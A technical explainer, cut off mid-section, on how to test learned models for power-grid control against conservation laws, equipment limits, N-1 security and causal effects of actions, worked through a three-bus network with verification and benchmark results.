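# Testing whether AI models respect physical causes and constraints before they control infrastructure

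## Learned controllers and the physics they must respect

A controller turns measurements of a plant into commands to its equipment. It can be a simple thermostat, the software that holds the voltage steady at a substation, or, for many decisions on a power grid, a group of people in a control room. Engineers used to write automatic controllers from equations they could inspect line by line. Researchers and companies now also build learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting data, to run or advise on power grids, cooling plants, vehicles and fusion devices. A bad command in any of these can damage equipment or cut off supply, so someone has to check beforehand whether the model respects the physics of the plant. The methods for checking this come from power engineering, control theory and machine learning. The power grid is a convenient place to learn them because engineers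 have long known its equations and a reader can solve a small network by hand.

### Advising and acting

In *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations*, Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues (2022) divide a grid operator's work into four steps: perceiving the state of the grid, working out what it means, projecting what would follow from possible actions, and carrying one out. Some actions are discrete, such as switching a line or changing the connections inside a substation, while others are continuous, such as adjusting a generator's output. Each action changes which actions are available later, and the operator must often decide with little time and imperfect measurements. An "agent" in AI has the same role here as a "controller" in control theory.

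A learned model can suggest one or more actions to an operator, who decides which to carry out, or it can send commands straight to the equipment. Advice is safer, but only to the extent that the operator has the time and an independent way to judge it. An operator who can run a standard grid calculation on a suggested action has a much stronger safeguard than one who must accept or refuse it within seconds, based on how often the model has been right before.

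### Four kinds of learned model

A surrogate is a learned model that approximates a slower physical calculation. Its developers run a trusted simulation many times, then train a neural network to reproduce the results. The surrogate sends no commands itself, but planners and controllers act on its outputs. It is, in principle, the easiest of the four kinds to check, because a tester can rerun the original calculation on a sample of cases.

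Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*. At each time step, the agent observes the system's state *s* and chooses an action *a*. The system moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent receives a numerical reward R(*s*, *a*). Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that maximizes the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. A physical limit affects the policy only if the designers build it into the simulator, the reward or the set of permitted actions.

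TenneT, the Dutch grid operator, tried this on part of its 110 kV network in the north of the Netherlands, where new solar parks threaten to overload the lines. The controller could change the connections at seven substations. Viebahn and colleagues report about 200 configurations with one substation changed, 15,000 with two and 600,000 with three. At one second per calculation, checking every three-substation configuration would take about a week. In a simulated day, the agent trained by reinforcement learning removed all the overloads by reconfiguring two or three substations, while a simple controller that picked the best single change at each moment only reduced them.

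A world model predicts how a system's state will change, often given an action. In the notation above, it is an estimate of P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), fitted to recorded or simulated sequences. A planning program can test candidate actions in the model and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. This makes the model's errors more dangerous than their average size suggests, because the planner tends to choose actions whose predicted outcomes are too favorable.

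The fourth kind is an agent built on a language model, which reads and writes text and calls other programs as tools. One such system, from the software vendor OATI, reads outage notes at the California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid. OATI says it cut daily outage processing from six hours to 30 minutes while operators still made every critical decision. OATI also warns that general-purpose AI tools can give authoritative-sounding answers with no understanding of power flow. As a vendor of specialised tools, it has an interest in making that argument, but a tester can check the claim. The kinds can also be combined. A language-model agent might call a surrogate and turn its output into a recommendation, and the operator may then never see the surrogate's numbers.

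### Grid projects in late 2026

Much of the current American work falls under the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to apply AI to science and energy. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 projects selected for award negotiations in July. Their teams get access to AI models, agent frameworks and supercomputers. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads one of the projects, on decisions in power system planning and operation (PNNL, 2026). The department is also developing AI agents to find errors in applications to connect new plants to the grid, according to POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*, an interview with the programme's director, Darío Gil. Grid operators find 80% to 90% of those applications deficient.

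A later funding round gave $14.2 million over three years to GridFM, a surrogate for grid calculations. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* names MIT and several utilities among the partners and sets a goal of simulating 1 billion scenarios in 24 hours. In POWER Magazine, Gil illustrates the need for so many with a model of the Texas grid that has 2,000 nodes and 1,000 possible connection points for new plants or loads. Testing each point against 4,000 possible equipment failures and ten daily demand patterns in five-minute steps requires more than 10 billion calculations. Gil estimates that these would take 20 years by conventional methods and expects GridFM to need two months. In Stony Brook University's *Stony Brook AI Expert Highlights Grid Innovation at Genesis Mission Summit*, project leader Hendrik Hamann claims speed-ups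 of up to 1,000 times for some analyses. These speed figures don't show how often GridFM's answers are wrong or in which direction.

ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, has taken similar steps. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a forecasting tool for batteries and large flexible loads, and another that flags anomalies in market prices. A later ERCOT roadmap (2025) includes machine-learning models for optimal power flow, the problem of choosing generator outputs that meet demand at least cost within the grid's limits. Walton (2026) reported in *Machine Learning Curves*, a December article about planning new grid connections, that ERCOT and MIT were working together on machine learning.

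Viebahn and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning for power systems had remained a research niche without substantial deployment. Funding is now much larger, but the projects described here still mostly use AI for planning, forecasting and advice. Direct control by learned models is under development in other fields, including fusion.

### A network of three buses

A grid with three buses is enough to show the relevant physics. A bus is a point where lines, generators and loads connect. Three lines join the buses in a triangle, and each can carry at most 100 MW. Every bus has a generator, and all the demand is at bus 3. The lines have equal reactance, *x*, which measures how strongly a line opposes alternating current.

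Power flow is the calculation of voltages and line flows from generation and demand. On a line with negligible resistance, the power flowing from bus *i* to bus *j* is

V_i V_j sin(θ_i − θ_j) / *x*

where V is the size of the voltage at each bus and θ is its phase angle, which describes the timing of the voltage's oscillation. The AC power flow calculation solves the full nonlinear equations, including line losses and reactive power, the power that surges back and forth without doing net work and that strongly affects voltage. The DC approximation simplifies all this. It neglects losses, sets every voltage to its nominal value of 1, and replaces the sine of a small angle with the angle itself. What remains is linear:

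flow from *i* to *j* = (θ_i − θ_j) / *x*

Despite the name, the current is still alternating. The equation merely has the same form as the one for a direct-current circuit.

Now let the generator at bus 1 send an amount P to bus 3 while the generator at bus 2 stands idle. Nothing enters or leaves the network at bus 2, so whatever arrives there from bus 1 must go on to bus 3. The flows on lines 1–2 and 2–3 are therefore equal, which means that the angle drops by the same amount along each:

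θ_1 − θ_2 = θ_2 − θ_3

The drop along the direct line, θ_1 − θ_3, is the sum of these two equal drops. Line 1–3 therefore carries twice as much as line 1–2. The two flows leaving bus 1 must add up to P, so the direct line carries 2P/3 and the path through bus 2 carries P/3.

By symmetry, power from bus 2 also goes two thirds directly and one third the long way round. Because the equations are linear, the effects add. If the generators at buses 1 and 2 produce g1 and g2, then

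- line 1–3 carries (2g1 + g2)/3
- line 2–3 carries (g1 + 2g2)/3
- line 1–2 carries (g1 − g2)/3, counted as positive from bus 1 to bus 2.

Generation at bus 3 serves the demand on the spot and uses no line.

Suppose demand is 150 MW and bus 1 supplies all of it. The direct line then carries exactly 100 MW and the other two carry 50 MW each, so the grid is within its limits. But a tree or a lightning strike can disconnect a line at any moment. A grid is N-1 secure if it stays within its limits after losing any single component, which this arrangement would not do. The table compares it with one in which bus 1 supplies 100 MW and bus 3 generates the other 50 MW itself.

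| Line out of service | Flows with 150 MW from bus 1 (lines 1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | Flows with 100 MW from bus 1 and 50 MW from bus 3 (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 100, 50 | 33, 67, 33 |
| 1–3 | 150, out, 150 | 100, out, 100 |
| 1–2 | out, 150, 0 | out, 100, 0 |
| 2–3 | 0, 150, out | 0, 100, out |

In the first arrangement, losing any one of the three lines puts 150 MW on a line built for 100 MW, while the second arrangement can lose any one of them without an overload. With every line in service, buses 1 and 2 could together send up to 200 MW to bus 3, but if either line into bus 3 fails, the other must carry everything. To guard against a line failure, the operator must therefore limit the total to 100 MW and buy the rest of the power from the generator at bus 3, even if it is expensive.

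Generators count as components too. If the one at bus 3 fails in the second arrangement, bus 2 can supply the missing 50 MW without overloading any line, provided it has spare capacity. The 4,000 equipment failures in Gil's Texas example correspond to the rows in this table.

### Three things that "respecting physics" can mean

The first is obeying conservation laws. At any node of a grid, the flow in must equal the flow out, as Priya Donti of MIT explained to Pillay (2025). Suppose bus 1 is sending 150 MW to bus 3, and a model predicts 100 MW on the direct line and 40 MW on each of the others. The predicted flow out of bus 1 is 10 MW too low, and so is the flow into bus 3. Engineers call this discrepancy a balance residual. A zero residual does not prove the answer right. A prediction of 75 MW along each route would conserve power at every bus, but the equal reactances force a split of two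 to one.

A physically possible state can still violate operating limits. A line rated at 100 MW can carry 120 MW, but it heats up and sags, and protective equipment may disconnect it. A model may therefore be accurate when it predicts 120 MW, but a command that produces that flow is still unacceptable. According to MIT News' *A faster problem-solving tool that guarantees feasibility*, learned models solve optimal power flow in a fraction of the time that conventional solvers need but may ignore some constraints, which could cause unsafe voltages or outages. Kyri Baker of the University of Colorado Boulder says in the article that a near-optimal solution for a physical system means nothing unless it is feasible, meaning that it satisfies the constraints.

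The third meaning is predicting correctly what an action will cause. Suppose a model has seen only data from the intact triangle with bus 2 idle, where line 1–2 always carries half as much power as line 1–3. An operator who is considering opening line 1–3 asks how much power line 1–2 would then carry. Opening line 1–3 would bring its flow to zero, so the learned ratio predicts zero on line 1–2 as well. With 150 MW coming from bus 1, line 1–2 would actually carry all 150 MW. The prediction is wrong because the ratio holds only while line 1–3 is in service. The model still described every past state correctly, and each of those states conserved power and could have been within limits.

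### Why a good record on past data is not enough

Developers usually judge a learned model by its error on data held back from training. Those data normally come from the same archive as the training data, so they contain the same patterns. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it meets in use. On the three-bus network, a single shift can make a model fail in all three senses.

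Suppose again that the archive contains only hours when every line was in service and the generator at bus 2 was idle. A model fitted to it learns that line 1–3 carries two thirds of the output at bus 1 and that each of the other lines carries one third. The data contain no information about the effect of generation at bus 2, so assume that fitting leaves this effect at zero. In the DC approximation, the model predicts every held-back hour without error.

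Then someone builds a solar park at bus 2. One afternoon bus 1 produces 120 MW and bus 2 produces 90 MW, to meet a demand of 210 MW. The model predicts 40 MW on line 1–2, 80 MW on line 1–3 and 40 MW on line 2–3. The true flows are 10, 110 and 100 MW. The predicted flows leave 90 MW unaccounted for at bus 2, and they put line 1–3 well within its limit when it is actually overloaded. The model also predicts that raising output at bus 2 by another 30 MW would leave the flow on line 1–3 unchanged, but the overload would grow by 10 MW.

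Real models have more varied training data and fail less crudely, but the problem remains. Notes on a talk about learned solvers, *Safe, Robust, and Generalizable Machine Learning for Power Systems* (2026), attribute part of the solvers' success to tuning for a particular distribution of grids and conditions, and infer that they will generalise less well. Small errors can also have unusually serious consequences. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Donti observes that people can usually correct a slightly wrong answer from a language model in their heads, while an error of the same size in optimising a grid can cause a large blackout.

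Grids are moving into conditions that their past operating data barely covers. TenneT expects flow patterns in the northern Netherlands that its operators have not dealt with before, as solar parks turn areas that mainly consumed power into areas that export it. For this reason, the competitions that the French grid operator RTE runs for grid-control agents include sudden line disconnections and energy mixes absent from the training data. A controller can also push the grid into unfamiliar conditions by itself. If past operators seldom reconfigured three substations in one day and a new agent does so routinely, the grid will spend its time in states that are rare in the past data, even if the weather, demand and equipment stay the same.

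## Checking outputs against conservation laws and equipment limits

A tester can run the first test of a learned model without knowing how the model works inside. The tester puts the model's output into the grid's equations and compares the results with the equipment's ratings. The tester relies on these equations and ratings being correct, so the test can't reveal a wrong line rating in the tester's file.

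### From an output to a set of violations

The tester begins by listing every equation and limit that applies. On a transmission grid, active power and reactive power must each balance at every bus. Each generator has a minimum and maximum output, each bus has a permitted voltage range, and each line has a maximum flow.

A surrogate that predicts the full state of the grid can break the balance equations, so the tester computes a residual at every bus. If a controller produces only a dispatch, which is a list of generator outputs, the tester has to run a power flow calculation before checking the limits.

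In the AC equations, the residual has two parts. Let Δp_i be the active power that the predicted state leaves unaccounted for at bus *i*, and Δq_i the reactive power. The size of the mismatch is

|ΔS_i| = √(Δp_i² + Δq_i²)

*PF∆* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) scores surrogates by the mean and maximum of this quantity on a benchmark of 859,800 solved cases from six grids. It uses this quantity instead of the distance from a reference solution because the power flow equations can have several solutions, and a model should not be penalized for finding a different valid one.

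The violation of an equipment limit is the amount by which a value exceeds it, or zero if the value is within the limit. On a 100 MW line, a flow of 120 MW counts as a 20 MW violation and a flow of 80 MW counts as zero. If the 80 MW flow counted as minus 20 MW, spare capacity on one line could cancel an overload on another.

A small prediction error can still cause a large violation. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, give the example of a line with a very low reactance of 0.0002 per unit, where "per unit" means a multiple of a base value. On that line, a voltage error of 0.01 per unit, or 1% of the base voltage, becomes a current error of about 50 per unit.

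The tester should fix the tolerances before seeing any results. Newton–Raphson, the standard iterative method for power flow, leaves residuals of around 10⁻⁶ per unit, or about 100 watts. Surrogates leave much larger residuals, so the tester has to base their tolerances on their intended use. An error of 1 MW is harmless when a surrogate predicts a flow of 50 MW on a line rated for 100 MW, but it can hide an overload when the predicted flow is 99.5 MW.

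The reference method can fail too. In tests by Rivera and colleagues, Newton–Raphson, starting from a standard first guess, solved only 65.7% of the cases on a 118-bus grid, although every case had a solution. Dropping the failures would make the test easier, so the tester should count them separately. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, recommend keeping the residuals, solver logs and failed runs for others to review. They add that stating the physical requirements in a language model's prompt does not replace numerical checks.

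### Why the mean is not enough

A mean residual of 1 MW over 100 cases could come from an error of 1 MW in every case or an error of 100 MW in a single case. A test report therefore needs the largest error and the share of cases outside tolerance as well as the mean.

Averaging across a grid creates a similar problem. On a 793-bus grid, one of the networks that Giraud and colleagues trained met 99.2% of active demand when measured across the whole system, but only 89.5% when measured bus by bus, because the system total let surpluses at some buses cancel shortfalls at others. *LUMINA* (2026), a benchmark for learned optimal power flow, combines balance residuals and line overloads into one score, scaled for grid size, and also reports each separately. The combined score is convenient for ranking models, but an operator needs the separate figures to tell a wrong prediction from an overloaded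 line.

### A dispatch that passes one test and fails the next

Take the three-bus network again, with its 100 MW lines and a demand of 150 MW at bus 3. A learned controller proposes 90 MW from bus 1, 60 MW from bus 2 and nothing from bus 3. Generation equals demand, and the formulas for the triangle give the flows:

- line 1–3: (2 × 90 + 60)/3 = 80 MW
- line 2–3: (90 + 2 × 60)/3 = 70 MW
- line 1–2: (90 − 60)/3 = 10 MW

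All three are within limits, so the dispatch passes. The tester then removes each line in turn and does the same for an alternative dispatch of 60, 40 and 50 MW.

| Line out of service | Flows with dispatch 90, 60, 0 (lines 1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | Flows with dispatch 60, 40, 50 (same order) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 80, 70 | 7, 53, 47 |
| 1–3 | 90, out, 150 | 60, out, 100 |
| 1–2 | out, 90, 60 | out, 60, 40 |
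| 2–3 | 60, 150, out | 40, 100, out |

If line 1–3 fails, line 2–3 must carry all 150 MW, which is 50 MW over its limit, so the first dispatch fails the N-1 test. Losing line 2–3 overloads line 1–3 by the same amount. The report for this dispatch would list no violations with the grid intact, violations in two of the three line outages, and a worst overload of 50 MW. The second dispatch passes both tests, though two of the outages leave a line exactly at its limit. It can also withstand the loss of any one generator if the other two have enough spare capacity.

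These are steady-state results. Meng and colleagues point out that a power flow calculation cannot show that the grid would settle into the new state after a disturbance. That requires a separate simulation of the grid's dynamics.

### Proving a bound on the worst case

A test set contains only some of the values that demand can take within a range. Formal verification of a neural network puts an upper bound on how far its outputs can violate a constraint anywhere in that range.

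A network with a single neuron is enough to show the method. Suppose that bus 2 is idle and that demand *d* lies between 60 and 150 MW. The network sets the output of bus 3 to

g3 = 1.25 × max(*d* − 110, 0)

and bus 1 supplies the rest. For N-1 security, bus 1 may send at most 100 MW. At demands of 80, 100 and 150 MW, it sends 80, 100 and 100 MW, so a test set with these three cases would show no violation.

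To find the true worst case, a solver maximizes the violation, *d* − g3 − 100, over every permitted demand. The difficulty is the "max" function, known as a ReLU, which many neural networks apply at each neuron. It consists of two straight pieces, and a variable *b* that can only be 0 or 1 selects between them. If *y* is the neuron's input, *z* its output, and L and U the lowest and highest values that *y* can take (here −50 and 40), the conditions are

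*z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *y*, *z* ≤ U*b*, *z* ≤ *y* − L(1 − *b*)

When *b* = 0, *z* must be zero and the violation is *d* − 100, which reaches 10 MW at a demand of 110 MW. When *b* = 1, *z* must equal *y* and the violation is 37.5 − 0.25*d*, which falls from 10 MW to zero as demand rises from 110 to 150 MW. The largest violation for any demand in the range is therefore 10 MW.

Each extra neuron doubles the number of combinations, so 150 neurons give up to 2¹⁵⁰. Solvers handle this by ruling out large groups at once. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) verified networks with three layers of 50 neurons on grids of up to 300 buses. They used the DC approximation and let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For line and generator limits, the solver took 1.4 minutes on average to find the exact worst case.

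The AC equations are much harder because they contain products of voltages. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, cite an earlier attempt to find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid, in which the solver did not finish within five hours.

Giraud and colleagues use newer software, αβ-CROWN, which gives up some exactness for speed. It encloses the network's output between two simpler functions that it can bound quickly. If the upper function stays within the limit, so does the network. Otherwise the software splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. To find the worst case, the researchers use the software to test whether the violation can exceed a threshold, then raise or lower the threshold according to the result. When time runs out, they keep the lowest ceiling on the violation proved so far,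 though the true worst case may be much smaller.

They also trained a second version of each network with a penalty on the worst-case bound. The table compares average violations, the worst violations found in data, and the worst-case bounds from verification. The AC figures are for networks that predict all voltages, and are converted from per-unit values on a 100 MVA base.

| Grid and limit tested | Average (MW) | Worst in data (MW) | Verified worst case (MW) |
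|---|---|---|---|
| 118 buses, DC, line flow | 1.35 | 15.6 | 510.8 (exact) |
| 300 buses, DC, line flow | 96 | 693 | 3,449 (exact) |
| 118 buses, AC, generator output, ordinary training | 2.2 | 121 | at most 7,098 |
| 118 buses, AC, generator output, worst-case training | 1.5 | 148 | at most 232 |
| 793 buses, AC, generator output, ordinary training | 0.1 | 75 | at most 382,000 |
| 793 buses, AC, generator output, worst-case training | 0.1 | 76 | at most 466 |

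In the first row, the exact worst case is 33 times the worst violation in 100,000 samples and almost 380 times the average. This is the best evidence here that even a large test set can miss the inputs that cause the largest violations.

The 382,000 MW violation in the AC rows is about 29 times the nominal load of the entire 793-bus grid, so the figure mainly reflects how loose the bound is. Worst-case training reduced the bound to 466 MW but left the worst violation in the test data almost unchanged. Much of the gain therefore seems to come more from a tighter provable bound than from a change in the network's behavior. A clearer result came from a 57-bus grid, where the researchers proved that their specially trained network never overloads a line within the permitted range of demand.

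The largest networks in this study have three layers of 250 neurons, or fewer than a million adjustable weights. *GENCO* (Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate developed at IBM Research and partner institutions whose largest version has 20.1 million weights. Verification of grid models has thus reached realistic grid sizes, but only with fairly small networks.

A proof also holds only for the inputs it covers. Both verification studies assume that every line is in service, so an outage requires a new proof. Venzke and colleagues found the worst cases at the edges of the permitted demand range. When they narrowed the range from 60–100% to 68–92% without retraining, the worst cases on three grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size. A developer can therefore reduce the worst cases by training a network on a wider range of demand than it will handle in use.

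### Penalties, projection and repair

Developers have three main ways to reduce violations. The simplest is to penalize them during training. *Diffusion-based learning framework for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Weighted Bootstrapped Refinement* (2025) gives a typical formula for the quantity that training minimizes:

cost + λ_g ‖max(*g*, 0)‖² + λ_h ‖*h*‖²

Here *g* measures how far the output is beyond each limit, *h* contains the balance residuals, and the two weights λ set how heavily violations are penalized. Both weights are 5 in that study's experiments.

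A penalty does not guarantee that a network respects the limit, even if training finds the best possible solution. Suppose power from bus 3 costs 10 more per MWh than power from bus 1. Exceeding the 100 MW limit by *v* megawatts then saves 10*v* and adds a penalty of 5*v*². The total is lowest at *v* = 1, so a perfectly trained network would overload the line by 1 MW. A larger weight would shrink the violation but not remove it. Puech and colleagues note that penalty methods are sensitive to the choice of weights and often need a long search for good ones.

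The second approach builds the constraints into the model. In *DC3* (2021), the neural network outputs only some of the variables. A completion step calculates the rest from the equations, and a correction step then adjusts the result to reduce any limit violations, though it may stop before eliminating them. On the three-bus network, the model would set the outputs for buses 1 and 2, and completion would calculate the output bus 3 needs to meet the remaining demand, so power would balance exactly. With the AC equations, completion requires an iterative solver, and the balance is only as accurate as the solver's solution.

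A projection replaces the output with the nearest one that satisfies every constraint. In the dispatch of 90, 60 and 0 MW, buses 1 and 2 produce 150 MW together, but the N-1 limit allows them only 100 MW. The nearest pair of outputs within that limit is 65 and 35 MW, and bus 3 supplies the remaining 50 MW. An exact projection guarantees a feasible dispatch if one exists. According to Puech and colleagues, it also requires more computation and a more complicated model.

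Enforcing one constraint exactly can shift the error to another. *GENCO* calculates the reactive output of generators from the balance equations, which makes the reactive residual at their buses zero but allows small violations of the generators' limits. HH-MPNN, a rival model, keeps reactive output within those limits but usually leaves larger reactive residuals. A tester who checked only the residuals or only the limits would rank the models wrongly.

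The third approach passes the network's output to a conventional solver, which repairs it. The guarantee depends on which problem the solver handles. One type of network that Giraud and colleagues tested predicts generator outputs and voltages, and a power flow solver calculates the rest. Once the solver converges, power balances exactly, but the solver does not correct overloaded lines. On the 300-bus grid, the worst overload in the test data was 1.2 per unit. The solver also takes time, so on the 793-bus grid this approach was 140 times faster than full AC optimal power flow, while a network that predicted all voltages directly was about 60,000 times faster.

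*Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (2026) adds a step that uses the violations exposed by the power flow calculation to revise the dispatch. According to the paper, existing methods of this kind expose these violations but don't act on them.

To strictly guarantee that outputs are feasible, the solver has to enforce the equipment limits as well as the balance equations. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) concludes that this optimization remains necessary because a neural network cannot predict generator settings without any error. In its tests on a grid with 9,241 buses and 1,445 generators, a version that solved only the power-flow equations still violated limits, mostly on reactive output. Even a full solver can fail to converge, so the system needs a fallback. The paper's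 outage tests excluded cases in which the simpler DC problem had no optimal solution or the AC equations were numerically unstable, so its results don't cover some of the outages in which repairing the neural network's output is most likely to fail.

### What happens when a line is removed

A surrogate trained on one grid layout can fail when a line is removed because its weights fit only that layout (*Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*, 2026). A graph neural network, which passes information along the grid's connections, can take the new layout as an input. *CANOS* (2024), a graph neural network for optimal power flow, comes within 1% of the lowest cost in as little as 33 to 65 milliseconds. Its developers say this design makes it robust to changes in the grid's layout.

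Rivera and colleagues adapted the design to power flow as CANOS-PF and found that the architecture alone is not enough. The table gives the mean mismatch per bus on a 118-bus grid with up to two components (lines or generators) out of service. The last column covers cases near the maximum load the grid can carry.

| Model and training data | Intact (MVA) | One out (MVA) | Two out (MVA) | Near the loading limit (MVA) |
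|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANOS-PF, intact grid only | 2.7 | 70 | 56 | 110 |
| CANOS-PF, with outages | 4.0 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 72 |
| *GENCO*, with outages | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 22 |
| Newton–Raphson, where it converged | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

When CANOS-PF was trained on data without outages, its mean error rose 26-fold after the loss of one component. Its largest mismatch was about 24,000 MVA, several times the grid's total load. Training with outages removed most of the increase in mean error, but the largest mismatch with one component out was still 690 MVA.

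*GENCO*'s mean error is about a tenth of CANOS-PF's in the outage cases, and less than 1% of the mean power at a bus. But Puech and colleagues report very large worst-case errors for every learned model they tested, often several times the mean power at a bus. They don't say how many cases have errors this large, which a tester would need to know.

*GENCO* also reports results on OPFData, a collection of optimal power flow problems, using the version in which the grid may have lost a component. On the 118-bus grid, the mean overload across all lines, including those nowhere near their limits, was 0.0018% of the mean line limit. Summed over the grid's 186 lines, this is a total overload of about 0.8 MVA in an average case, compared with 25 MVA for HH-MPNN. *GENCO*'s total is still small, but it gives a better idea than the mean of what an operator would face.

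*Admittance Sensitivity-Informed Modular GP for Scalable Topology-Adaptive Power-Flow Learning* (Caetano, Maciel and Gupta, 2026) tested up to three simultaneous outages on a 1,354-bus grid. The typical voltage error was 0.0023 per unit. That is a good average, but a low average voltage error cannot rule out large errors in line flows, as the low-reactance example showed.

*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) avoids training on outages by representing a missing line as an intact line with extra power added at one end and removed at the other. In the three-bus network, with the dispatch of 90, 60 and 0 MW, line 1–3 carries 80 MW. If a fictitious 240 MW is added at bus 1 and removed at bus 3, two thirds of it, or 160 MW, takes the direct line, which then carries 240 MW, exactly the fictitious amount. The other two lines carry 90 and 150 MW, just as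 they would after a real outage. In practice, the method finds the right amount by repeated estimates. It can handle the loss of almost any single line, except those whose loss would split the grid in two. However, the surrogate must be accurate for the fictitious inputs, which in this example put 330 MW into bus 1 to serve a demand of 150 MW.

A grid the model has never seen is harder still. When Puech and colleagues trained *GENCO* on the 118-bus grid and tested it on a 500-bus grid, its mean error was 870 MVA per bus. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) looked for training methods that would help with the same 500-bus grid. Training directly to reduce the balance residual substantially helped two of the three models. Randomly varying the electrical properties of lines during training cut the third model's error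 by up to 54.6%. Adding more random outages gave inconsistent results, possibly because some altered grids had no valid solution. None of the methods matched training on the 500-bus grid itself.

*Loop-OPF* (2026) tested learned dispatch on four grids, each with 14 line and generator outages absent from the training data. Its flow violations were at most 1.6%, lower than those of two rival models. The model received the grid's layout after each outage and chose a new dispatch for it, but N-1 security depends on the dispatch chosen before the outage. A model could respond to the loss of line 1–3 with a perfect dispatch of 60, 40 and 50 MW, yet its earlier dispatch could have left line 2–3 carrying 150 MW until the generators adjusted.

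## Testing whether the model predicts the effects of actions

A model can pass every check on balance and limits and still give bad advice, because those checks apply to one state of the grid at a time. A controller has to predict how raising one generator's output will change the next state. Inferring this from operating logs can give the wrong answer, even when the logs are accurate and the plant has run well.

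### An operator's rule that reverses the sign

This example uses the three-bus network with every line in service and ignores N-1 security. Generator 2 produces a constant 40 MW. Operators sensibly set G3, the local generation at bus 3, higher when the demand *d* at that bus is higher.

G3 = 0.5 × (*d* − 100)

Generator 1 supplies the rest, which is *d* − 40 − G3. The formula for the triangle then gives

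flow on line 1–3 = (2*d* − 40 − 2 × G3)/3

An analyst who has only the logs of G3 and the line flow finds a different relationship. Under the operators' rule, *d* always equals 100 + 2 × G3, so the logged hours all satisfy

flow on line 1–3 = 53.3 + 0.667 × G3

Flow and local generation rise together in the logs because both follow demand. This is confounding, in which a common cause produces a misleading correlation between two variables.

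An intervention sets a variable directly, regardless of the value it would otherwise have taken. If an operator overrides the rule and raises G3 by 1 MW at fixed demand, generator 1 produces 1 MW less and line 1–3 carries 0.667 MW less. A model fitted to G3 alone predicts that the line will carry 0.667 MW more.

Suppose demand reaches 246 MW. The rule sets G3 to 73 MW, and line 1–3 carries 102 MW, which is 2 MW over its limit. A controller that relied on the fitted model would cut G3 to 70 MW and expect the flow to fall to 100 MW, but it would rise to 104 MW. The right action is to raise G3 to 76 MW.

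Adding demand as an input does not help. The rule makes G3 an exact function of demand, so the logs never contain a change in one without a change in the other. Many formulas therefore fit them perfectly, including these four:

| Formula for the flow on line 1–3 | Error on the logs | Predicted change if G3 rises by 10 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 53.3 + 0.667 × G3 | 0 | +6.7 MW |
| 20 + 0.333 × *d* | 0 | 0 |
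| 26.7 + 0.267 × *d* + 0.133 × G3 | 0 | +1.3 MW |
| −13.3 + 0.667 × *d* − 0.667 × G3 | 0 | −6.7 MW |

Only the last formula gives the true effect. A common fitting method, which breaks ties in favor of small coefficients, would produce the third and still get the sign of the effect wrong. Neither another year of the same logs nor a held-out test set drawn from them would help, because all four formulas would score perfectly.

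### Pearl's three levels and the causal hierarchy theorem

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. Association concerns what tends to occur together. In these logs, for example, a flow of 93.3 MW usually accompanies a G3 of 60 MW. Intervention concerns what an action would cause. If an operator set G3 to 60 MW while demand was 200 MW, the flow would be 80 MW. Pearl writes P(*y* | *x*) for the probability of *y* among cases where *x* happened to occur, and P(*y* | do(*x*)) for its probability when someone makes *x* occur.

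Counterfactual questions concern how a past event would have gone if something had been different. For example, if line 1–3 tripped on Tuesday afternoon, would it have stayed in service had the operator generated 10 MW more at bus 3? The answer depends on conditions that afternoon as well as on the general effect of G3. A controlled experiment can't settle such questions by itself, because nobody can repeat the same afternoon with different generation. Investigators need the counterfactual level after an accident, but a tester deciding whether to let a controller act mostly needs the level of intervention.

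*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) includes an invented medical example in which the first two levels give different answers. Among patients who took a drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with a symptom that appears only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The doctors' rule affects these records in the same way that the operators' rule affects the logs.

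The chapter's main result, the causal hierarchy theorem, is that data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at a higher level. "Almost never" means that a system of causes drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. For the step from association to intervention, there are no exceptions. For any system, there is another that would produce the same observations but respond differently to some action. The four formulas in the table illustrate this on a small scale.

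The proof covers systems with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops. A plant with a feedback controller fits this description only if each variable counts as a separate variable at each time step. The theorem also applies only without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues state that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, and much of their chapter explains which assumptions make causal conclusions possible.

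Data cannot always confirm those assumptions. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) extended the theorem to infinitely many variables and proved that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to justify, in general, inferring counterfactuals from experimental results. The difficulty remains even when the order of events is known.

### Three ways to recover the effect

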